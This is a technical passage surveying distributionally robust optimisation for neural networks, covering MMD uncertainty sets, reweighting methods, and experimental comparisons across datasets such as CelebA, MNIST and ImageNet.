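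For a network, finding the worst case over the restricted set is still a convex problem in the weights, which is the main advantage of reweighting. The drawback is that $K$ has 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 examples and takes about 14 gigabytes in single precision, or 4 terabytes for a million examples. If the kernel does not change during training, one can factorise $K$ once, but each use of a full factorisation still takes time proportional to $n^2$, compared with roughly $n$ for each trial in the l_2 search.

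Near-duplicates also make the weights unstable. The formula divides the difference in loss within a pair by one minus the pair's similarity, so at a similarity of 0.999 it multiplies the difference by 1,000 until a weight reaches zero. The convergence theorems for Cressie–Read sets do not cover this case, but the weaker result for subgradient methods on the full dataset does.

### What the full set contains

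The full MMD set lets probability move anywhere, including to unseen inputs. MMD behaves like a transport distance when probability moves a short way, but levels off for longer moves. Suppose the new scanner again brightens each of 1,000 pixels by 0.01, and use a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 3$. This shift has an MMD of at most 0.11. Raising the small hospital's share from 10% to 50% has an MMD of at most 0.57, however different the two hospitals' images are. The Wasserstein distances for these two shifts were 0.32 and 4.

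The set can also contain the true distribution with a small radius. For a Gaussian kernel, Staib and Jegelka show that

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2+\sqrt{2\log(1/\eta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

is enough with probability at least $1-\eta$, in any dimension. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.018. A Wasserstein ball needs a radius that shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$.

If the loss itself belongs to the kernel's function space, then $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ is the inner product of $\ell$ and $\mu_Q$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

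$$\text{robust loss} \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i) + \varepsilon\,\|\ell(\theta;\cdot)\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

Staib and Jegelka point out that this bound holds at every radius, whereas the gradient penalty for Wasserstein sets is in general only an approximation for small radii. With the radius above, the right-hand side also bounds the expected loss on unseen data, whatever the size of the network. The bound would therefore be very attractive if the network's loss had a small kernel norm.

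### The kernel norm of a network's loss

Even simple losses can lie outside the function space $\mathcal H$. For example, the Gaussian kernel function $k(z_0,\cdot)$ has norm 1 in $\mathcal H$, but its square is a narrower Gaussian that is not in $\mathcal H$. Staib and Jegelka solve this problem for kernel ridge regression, which fits a function $f$ from $\mathcal H$ using squared error. They prove that the product of two functions in $\mathcal H$ belongs to the space of a Gaussian kernel with the smaller bandwidth $\sigma/\sqrt2$, and that its norm there is at most the product of their norms in $\mathcal H$.

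If the fitted function and the target function both have norm at most $\Lambda$, and the data contain no noise, the expected squared error then exceeds the average on the sample by at most

$$\frac{8\Lambda^2}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\eta)}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. This matches the standard bound up to a small constant. The proof also suggests penalising the norm of $f^2$ instead of the usual $\|f\|^2$. In a simulated regression, the new penalty gave a lower error when well tuned and was less sensitive to its exact strength.

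Deep networks have no comparable bound. Functions in the Hilbert space of a Gaussian kernel are infinitely smooth, so the loss of a network with rectified linear units generally lies outside that space. Staib and Jegelka note that a function in the space can approximate any continuous loss on a compact domain. If the approximation $\ell'$ is within $\tau$ of the loss everywhere, the robust loss is at most the mean loss plus $\varepsilon\|\ell'\|_{\mathcal H} + 2\tau$. A closer approximation reduces $\tau$ but usually has a larger norm.

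The radius no longer depends on the dimension, but the norm, and hence the penalty, can grow exponentially with it, even for a smooth loss between 0 and 1. The bump $\exp(-\|x\|_2^2/(2s^2))$ with $s=\sigma$ is a kernel function and has norm 1. With $s = 0.8\sigma$ its norm is about $1.10^d$, which is 1.1 in one dimension and more than $10^{32}$ in 784 dimensions. The bound above would then add more than $10^{30}$ to a loss that cannot exceed 1.

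A tighter bound would not remove the main difficulty, because the set itself is very large. Suppose we give any single input a probability of $\delta$ and scale down the nominal distribution to make room. With a Gaussian kernel, this changes the distribution by at most $\sqrt2\,\delta$. With $\delta = \varepsilon/\sqrt2$, the new distribution lies in the set, so

$$\text{robust loss} \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i) + \delta\,\sup_z\ell(\theta;z).$$

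For 60,000 examples and a radius of 0.018, $\delta$ is about 0.013. If a network has a mean loss of 0.1 but a loss of 20 on some input, however unnatural, its robust loss is at least 0.36. Calculating the robust loss therefore requires information about the highest loss anywhere in the input space, as it does for the full total variation set.

If the loss is unbounded, the robust loss is infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, describe this as a general problem for sets that allow a small share of arbitrary contamination. Assuming that the loss belongs to $\mathcal H$ avoids this problem, because with a Gaussian kernel such a loss never exceeds its norm in $\mathcal H$. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that the data space is compact.

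### Covering the loss from above

Kernel distributionally robust optimisation, the method of Zhu and colleagues, does not require the loss to belong to the function space. It looks for a function $f$ in $\mathcal H$ and a constant $f_0$ whose sum is at least as large as the loss everywhere:

$$\ell(\theta; z) \le f_0 + f(z) \quad\text{for all } z.$$

For every $Q$ in the MMD set, it follows that

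$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le f_0+\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le f_0 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest such bound equals the robust loss, however the loss depends on the parameters, including for nonconvex networks. In Husain's identity, $f$ is the part of the loss called $g_2$. The narrow bump is also easy to bound, since $f = 0$ and $f_0 = 1$ give a bound of 1.

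The inequality is difficult to handle because it must hold for every $z$. Checking it for a given $f$ means maximising $\ell - f$ over all inputs, which is again a nonconcave problem when the loss comes from a network.

Zhu and colleagues show that checking the inequality only at the training examples can underestimate the robust loss. Their example has a single data point at 0, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=\sqrt2$, the loss $\max(0, |\theta+z|-1)$ and a radius of about 1.12. If the inequality has to hold only at $z=0$, then $\theta=0$ and $f=f_0=0$ give an apparent robust loss of 0. But the uncertainty set contains a distribution that gives the points 0 and 2 a probability of one half each, and its expected loss is 0.5. The distribution with all its probability at 2 is on the boundary of the set and has an expected loss of 1.

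For larger problems, Zhu and colleagues represent $f$ by random Fourier features, a finite set of random waves that approximates the kernel. Each step draws some training examples and some additional test points, then updates the network, $f$ and $f_0$ together to lower the bound while preventing the loss from exceeding $f_0+f$ at the test points.

Controlling the average excess over points drawn from the whole domain is enough in theory, but a finite sample can easily miss the worst region. In 784 dimensions, a cube with half the domain's side length fills only about $10^{-236}$ of the domain's volume. When Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they restricted the domain to small boxes around the training images. This makes the search more realistic but excludes much of the full set. They also warn that statistical results for choosing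 the radius do not directly apply when someone perturbs the test inputs.

In *Analysis of Kernel Mirror Prox for Measure Optimization*, Dvurechensky and Zhu (2024) keep the worst-case distribution as an explicit variable. Each step multiplies the distribution's density at $z$ by a factor that grows exponentially with $\ell(\theta;z)-f(z)$, then normalises the density. After $N$ steps, the robust loss is within order $1/N$ of its minimum, or order $1/\sqrt N$ with noisy gradients.

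The loss need not be concave or convex in the input, which Dvurechensky and Zhu present as a major advantage over most work on Wasserstein sets. However, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global minimum only if the loss is convex in the parameters, though they note that it still runs without this condition. The rescaling step also requires an integral over the whole input space, which one can only approximate for images.

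### Choosing the radius and the centre

Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, regard the general formulas for the radius as too conservative in practice. They estimate it with the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw $n$ examples with replacement from the training sample.
2. Compute the MMD between the redrawn sample and the original one, using only entries of $K$.
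3. Repeat this many times, and choose a radius that exceeds 95% of the results.

For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, they report a value of 0.013. The bootstrap algorithm returns the squared MMD, so the corresponding radius is about 0.11. Forgetting the square root would make the radius almost nine times too small. Their general bound gives 0.34 for the same sample. The bootstrap accounts only for sampling error, so protection against distribution shift requires a larger radius.

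A bounded kernel limits how far outliers in the training data can move the centre of the set. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing a fraction $\eta$ of a distribution moves its mean embedding by at most $\sqrt2\,\eta$, however extreme the new values are. The Wasserstein distance between the original and altered distributions grows as the outliers move further away.

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, use this property to build a more reliable centre. They repeatedly reweight the sample at random, fit a statistical model by minimising the MMD each time, and average the fitted distributions. The radius needed to contain the true distribution is then at most the distance from that distribution to the best model, which more data do not reduce, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$.

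In the inventory and investment problems, this centre helped most when the training data contained outliers. In the inventory problem without contamination, two Bayesian sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence did better. The new method also takes more computation, and using it for images would require a good statistical model of them.

Chen and colleagues use held-out data to find a region that very probably contains most of the true distribution, and allow contamination by unseen inputs only inside it. The robust loss is a weighted average of the mean loss and the highest loss in the region, and a separate term bounds the contribution from outside. It takes 738 held-out examples to certify with 95% confidence that the region contains at least 95% of the distribution.

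For linear models and simple regions such as ellipsoids, the highest loss has an explicit formula for several common loss functions. A deep network again requires a search over inputs to find it. The paper's text experiment trains a linear classifier on fixed features and approximates the highest loss.

### The sets side by side

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) lists three requirements for an uncertainty set: it should reach beyond the training inputs, contain only realistic distributions and lead to a tractable problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that sets based on classic measures of discrepancy fail at least one of these.

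For networks, the clearest trade-off is between covering new examples and being able to compute the worst case. We can compute it exactly only for sets of distributions supported on the training examples. Among these sets, the restricted MMD set is worth the extra computation only if its kernel captures a similarity that matters for the expected shift. In the table below, the l_p sets are balls of likelihood ratios on the training sample, and the penalties are per unit of radius.

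| | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ | Transport | Restricted MMD | Full MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use of distance between examples | None | None | None | Cost of each move | Through the kernel | Through the kernel |
| Penalty at small radii | Half the range of the losses | Standard deviation | Mean absolute deviation from the median | Dual norm of the input gradient, averaged over examples | Deviation weighted by the inverse kernel matrix | At most the kernel norm of the loss |
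| Finding the worst case | Sorting, $n\log n$ | Search over one number, about $n$ per trial | Sorting, $n\log n$ | Search over inputs, easy only for smooth losses and small moves | Convex problem with an $n\times n$ matrix | Search over the whole input space |
| Radius that contains a continuous true distribution | None | None | None | Order $n^{-1/d}$ for $d>2$ | None | Order $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Fitness for networks | Exact robust loss, but one example can dominate | Exact robust loss and the strongest training theory | Exact robust loss, with smoothing for training | Practical for small input changes | Practical for modest samples or an approximate kernel matrix | Approximations only |

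## Experiments with reweighting and comparisons between sets

Robust training helps under distribution shift only if it produces a different network from ordinary training and that network does better on the new data. Neither is certain for uncertainty sets that reweight the training examples. The worst-case weights depend only on the training losses, and a large network can bring all of those losses close to zero.

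### When the network fits every training example

Suppose every training loss is at most 0.001. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the robust loss is also at most 0.001, whatever the exponent or radius. Parameters that bring every loss to zero minimise both the average loss and every robust loss. All such networks therefore have the same objective value, although they may behave very differently on new images.

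Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs from the background section and on two other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" usually appear in contradictions, so the rare group consists of sentences that contain a negation word but still follow from the other sentence. Robust training minimised the average loss of whichever group had the highest average loss.

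The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Strong l_2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong l_2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
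| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy even on the worst group, and robust training made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that robust training brings no improvement here, but their figures for the bird dataset show a gain of 17 points.

The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. The experiments did this either by multiplying the usual penalty on the squared l_2 norm of the parameters by 10,000 for the birds and by 1,000 for CelebA, or by stopping training after a few epochs. The network then has to fit some examples poorly, and the objective determines which. With the strong penalty on the bird dataset, the ordinary network correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for the robust network. With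 early stopping, robust training lowered average test accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

Strong regularisation also harms ordinary training on rare groups, so comparing the two methods within a row can exaggerate the benefit. The gains are still large when the best robust network is compared with the best ordinary network in the table: 26 points on the birds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. A stronger l_2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

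Networks still generalised less well to small groups. In the robust bird network with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.13 for a group of 56 and 0.017 for a group of 3,500.

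All these results depend on a group label for every training example. Optimisation over an l_p ball doesn't use such labels and can identify the rare groups only by their losses, so it may not achieve the same gains.

### Why different weights can lead to the same network

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, reweighting does not steer training towards a better network among the many that fit the data exactly. Their analysis covers methods that reweight the training examples at every step, including training with any reweighting set.

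In a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The example weights affect only these multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the initial parameters, fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore leads to the same parameters.

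For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and 2 and the parameters starting at zero. The parameters always have the form $(a, b, a+b)$. Fitting both examples requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=2$, so training ends at (0, 1, 1). The parameters (1, 2, 0) also fit both examples, but training cannot reach them with any choice of weights. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group-robust training all converged to the same parameters.

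A similar result holds for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. After long training, the predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks differ by $O(m^{-1/4})$, where $m$ is the width. The proof assumes a squared loss, smooth activation functions, a small learning rate and weights that converge to positive values. Regularisation makes little difference unless it is strong enough to clearly lower training performance, as it was in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

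The condition on the weights matters for l_p sets. A chi-squared penalty satisfies it, because its weights even out as the losses shrink. With a fixed radius, the weights may keep changing, and a large ball can give some examples zero weight. The result for linear models still holds in that case if every loss reaches zero, but the theorem for networks does not apply.

*Contextures* (2025) restates the finding that reweighting cannot improve on ordinary training, and notes that deleting examples would change the solution. In the example above, training on the first input alone ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 0.5 for the second input instead of 2. A robust method is unlikely to ignore a badly fitted example permanently, because the example's high loss would raise its weight again.

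This analysis does not cover transport sets, because perturbed inputs can add new directions. Real networks also have finite width and train for a limited time, which may explain the gain on the bird data with standard regularisation. Still, Zhai and colleagues cite two broad comparisons on real-world data in which reweighting methods mostly did no better than ordinary training.

### Error rates ignore which examples are wrong

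In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) raise a different objection, which applies even to models that cannot fit all the data. (This is Weihua Hu, not the Hu of the data-augmentation study described earlier.) If we judge a classifier by its error rate, each example has a loss of 0 or 1. The worst case moves as much weight as possible to the mistakes, and how much it can move depends only on how many there are. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate therefore also has the lower robust error rate, unless the robust error rate has reached 100%.

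Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence sets. The reasoning only requires the set to treat all examples alike, so it also applies to l_p balls of weights. It does not apply to restricted MMD sets in general, because their kernels distinguish between examples.

In the hospital example, suppose classifier C is wrong on all 10 images from the small hospital and right on the other 90. Classifier D is wrong on 1 image from the small hospital and 11 from the large one. When each hospital supplies half the images, C's error rate is 50% and D's is 11%. But in the smallest l_2 ball that contains this shift, C's robust error rate is 50% and D's is 55%, so robust selection picks C, as ordinary selection does.

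Networks usually train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead. Hu and colleagues prove two further results for this case. One shows that, with unlimited data, a model that can represent any function and a standard classification loss, robust training leads to the best classifier for the training distribution, at least on inputs that have positive probability under the worst-case distribution. This is less of a problem if a shift changes only how often each input occurs, and not how likely each label is for a given input, because the best classifier then stays the same.

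The other result covers finite data and models with a single output, including deep networks. Every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that gives more influence to examples with high losses. For an l_2 ball in which all weights are positive, one such loss is

$$\ell + \frac{\rho}{2s}(\ell - \bar\ell)^2,$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses at the stationary point, held fixed. The gradient of this expression is the gradient of $\ell$ times the worst-case likelihood ratio.

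Under mild conditions, the steeper loss is still a sensible surrogate for the error rate on the training distribution, so Hu and colleagues see no reason to expect it to protect against distribution shift. However, the theorem does not show that robust and ordinary training return the same classifier, because a model of limited capacity can make different mistakes under different losses. In regression, where training and testing use the same loss, the steeper loss can give the intended robustness.

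Their remedy is to restrict the shift to changes in the shares of groups, which the user defines, for example by class or by place and time of collection. With the same radius as before, the robust error rate is then 50% for C and 12% for D, so the method picks D. Allowing every mix of the groups gives the worst-group objective of Sagawa and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear classifiers and Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets of radius 0.5. They made twelve comparisons, eight with changing class shares and four with changing subcategory shares. Each entry below gives the error rate without a shift, then the error rate under the worst permitted change in shares.

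| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | Unstructured set | Structured set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data), classes | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0%, 14.4% | 11.5%, 15.9% | 12.7%, 13.8% |
| Letter recognition, subcategories | 17.5%, 52.1% | 28.0%, 60.1% | 34.2%, 43.0% |

Without a shift, the unstructured set had a higher error rate than ordinary training in all twelve comparisons, and under the worst shift it had a lower one in only two. The structured set had the lowest error rate under the worst shift in eleven comparisons, but it sometimes greatly increased the error rate without a shift, nearly doubling it on letter recognition. The tests also used the same groups and radius as training, which favours the structured method. Chi-squared sets showed a similar pattern.

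### Mislabelled examples

A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples all have the same high loss, and the network fits the other examples perfectly. For balls with $\rho = 1$ around a likelihood ratio of one, the worst case raises the total weight of the mislabelled examples as follows.

| $p$ | Weight on the mislabelled examples |
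|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 11% |
| ∞ | 2% |

A correctly labelled group with a 1% share and equally high losses would give the same figures, and robust training should protect such a group.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues give some indirect evidence of harm. With no distribution shift, the unstructured set raised the error rate on a satellite-image dataset from 25.2% to 30.8%. They suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain the set's poor results. A direct test would compare training on clean and deliberately mislabelled copies of the same data.

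They advise removing outliers before using f-divergence sets for regression. Weighting groups rather than individual examples also reduces the danger from outliers, because a wrong label then affects only its group's average loss. If 1% of a group's examples have a loss of 5 because of wrong labels, they raise the average by only about 0.05 and gain no more weight than the rest of the group.

Another option is to discard a small fraction of the highest losses before computing the weights. DORO, one of the robust methods that Zhai and colleagues list, does roughly this. But discarding can remove the examples that most need protection. In the bird dataset, discarding the highest 1% of losses would remove 48 images, almost as many as the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

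### Hardness-weighted sampling

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) report gains without group labels. They use a KL penalty, for which the worst-case weight of an example with loss $\ell_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta\ell_i}$, so a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on high losses. For losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.06, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.69.

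The method stores the most recent loss of every training example and draws each batch with these weights as probabilities. Because stored losses become out of date as the network changes, an optional correction multiplies an example's gradient by $e^{\beta(\text{new loss} - \text{stored loss})}$, within fixed limits. For 268 brain scans, the method needed about two kilobytes of extra memory and 0.006% more time per step.

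Fidon and colleagues first removed 99% of the threes from the MNIST training set and left the test set unchanged. Without regularisation, accuracy on threes was more than 15 points higher with $\beta = 10$ than with ordinary training. They conclude that the two methods reach different solutions. They also saw signs that reweighting made training converge faster, so part of the gap may be because the ordinary network learned the rare digit more slowly.

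In their second experiment, a network had to outline three tumour regions in brain scans from 19 institutions. The Dice score measures how much the network's outline overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores, so a lower value means more consistent results. The table compares the methods on 125 test cases with $\beta = 100$ and the better of two optimisers.

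| Region | Mean score, ordinary | Mean score, robust | Interquartile range, ordinary | Interquartile range, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 73.0 | 74.5 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Tumour core | 83.9 | 84.1 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Whole tumour | 90.7 | 90.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The improvement for the enhancing tumour came mainly from fewer poor outlines on scans from one source, The Cancer Imaging Archive. One would hope for this benefit when some sources are under-represented, but the differences are small for 125 cases. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the mean and median scores for every region were lower than with ordinary training.

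At $\beta = 100$, a difference of 0.01 between two losses makes one example 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the other. A large $\beta$ can therefore keep the weights uneven even when the losses are small. Fidon and colleagues also prove convergence to a nearly stationary point for sufficiently wide networks of rectified linear units. However, the results of Zhai and colleagues suggest that reweighting matters least in very wide networks.

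### Changes in label frequencies

Structured sets can also work for large networks. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) consider shifts that change how often each class occurs but not what its images look like. (Jingzhao Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang whose algorithms for Cressie–Read sets appear earlier.) A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images overall but about 80% in some classes, so a shift towards those classes could greatly increase its error rate.

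Zhang and colleagues use a KL ball around the class frequencies as their uncertainty set. They train on ordinary batches and multiply each example's gradient by the ratio of its class's current frequency to its original one. They then raise the frequencies of classes with high losses and, if the frequencies leave the ball, pull them back towards the original ones. To keep training stable, they cap the class losses at 2 when updating the frequencies and prevent any frequency from reaching zero.

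The researchers tested each network by searching for the class frequencies, within a chosen KL distance, that gave it the highest error rate. For large distances, robust training lowered this worst-case error rate by about 8 percentage points on the training images and 2.5 on the validation images. They averaged over ten runs and report similar results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The gain on the ImageNet training images also shows that the ordinary network still misclassified some of them, which left errors for reweighting to reduce.

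A radius of 0.1 worked best. Larger radii made training less stable and widened the gap between training and validation results. Even on the training images, the chosen radius did not match the size of shift the network could withstand.

The weights also had to adapt during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new network with weights fixed at the ordinary network's worst-case frequencies, it did not achieve the same reduction and did much worse on easy classes. Training on the worst class alone either behaved like ordinary training or failed, depending on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues mentioned an l_∞ limit on the class frequencies, which amounts to averaging the losses of the $k$ worst classes, but did not include it in the ImageNet comparison.

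### Wasserstein, KL and MMD on one task

*Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several distances within one training method. (Yankai Chen is not the Chen who studied contamination by unseen inputs.) Each input is an unordered collection, such as a group of users in a social network. The network converts each collection into a vector and must find collections similar to a query even if some of the query's elements are missing or wrong.

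For each training collection, the method finds a few close neighbours in the same batch. It then searches for the mixture of their vectors with the highest loss and adds that loss to the ordinary loss. The main version chooses neighbours by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages Wasserstein distances over many one-dimensional projections. Other versions use the ordinary Wasserstein distance, KL or MMD.

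The table gives the share of correct collections found in the first ten results on LiveJournal, a social network dataset. In the severe tests, the corruption affected about 40% of the elements.

| Distance used to choose neighbours | All tests | Clean queries | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.58% | 73.45% | 70.96% |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 74.86% | 75.64% | 73.25% |
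| Wasserstein | 74.72% | 75.32% | 73.10% |
| KL | 74.45% | 74.92% | 73.87% |
| MMD | 74.09% | 74.86% | 73.07% |

All four versions beat ordinary training by at least 1.5 points overall, but they differ by less than 0.8 points. KL did best under severe corruption. When Chen and colleagues used random collections from the batch instead of neighbours, the overall result fell to 72.92%. Using nearby collections therefore seems to matter much more than which distance defines "nearby".

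This is weak evidence about the uncertainty sets themselves. The KL version trains on mixtures of neighbours chosen by KL, not on a KL ball of reweighted examples. The paper lists a single setting for this task, with a radius of 0.1 and at most four neighbours, and describes no separate tuning for each distance. The validation data used for tuning contained the same kinds of corruption as the test data.

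### Sets built from a generative model

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* finds larger differences. Its uncertainty set contains the distributions that a generative model can produce while still reconstructing the training data well enough. Limiting the reconstruction loss bounds the KL divergence of the nominal distribution from the generated one. This reverses the usual direction and allows inputs that do not occur in the training data.

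The paper compares this set with KL and Wasserstein sets and with two earlier methods that use generative models. DRAGEN searches a Wasserstein ball in its generative model's compressed representation of the data, and P-DRO uses a generative model to represent the worst case in a KL set. Another baseline trains on extra data, which comes from a diffusion model for forecasting and from adding slight noise for images.

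In the forecasting task, a recurrent network learned to predict the carbon intensity of electricity from 438 sequences recorded in California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets came from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. In the image task, a small network trained on 4,096 MNIST digits. The eight test sets contained digits from MNIST and another collection, USPS, with and without noise or missing patches.

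| Method | Forecasting, mean squared error | Digits, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 62.03% |
| Extra data | 0.0271 | 66.16% |
| KL set | 0.0288 | 65.28% |
| Wasserstein set, l_2 cost | 0.0342 | 67.05% |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | Not tested |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 68.25% |
| Generative set | 0.0163 | 71.52% |

The KL set beat the Wasserstein set on 12 of the 14 forecasting tests, but the Wasserstein set won on 7 of the 8 digit tests. The kind of shift may partly explain this difference, since most of the digit tests changed the pixels, while the forecasting tests came from other places and years. It does not fully explain it, because the KL set still had the lower error (0.0388 against 0.0438) when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the forecasting inputs.

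Training on extra data did better than the KL and Wasserstein sets in forecasting, and better than the KL set on digits. Part of the generative set's advantage may therefore come from new examples rather than from optimising for the worst case. In forecasting, though, the generative set had a much lower error than training on extra data from a diffusion model.

The researchers chose each method's settings for the best average result on validation data. On digits, this gave a radius of 1 for KL, 3 for Wasserstein and 65 for the generative set. These radii measure different things. The image classifier had only eight hidden units and reached 85.6% on ordinary MNIST digits, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks that can fit all their training data.

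Training times also differed. In forecasting, ordinary training took 143 seconds and training with the KL set took 149, while the Wasserstein set took 2,896 and the generative set with a diffusion model took 1,897. A version with a smaller generative model, a variational autoencoder, took 494 seconds and had an error of 0.0168, almost as low as the diffusion version's.

Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes an l_p ball of weights or likelihood ratios, and the generative study also omits MMD. The only such l_p balls in the reweighting experiments above are the chi-squared sets of Hu and colleagues, with $p = 2$. None of the experiments tests an exponent other than 1, 2 or infinity.
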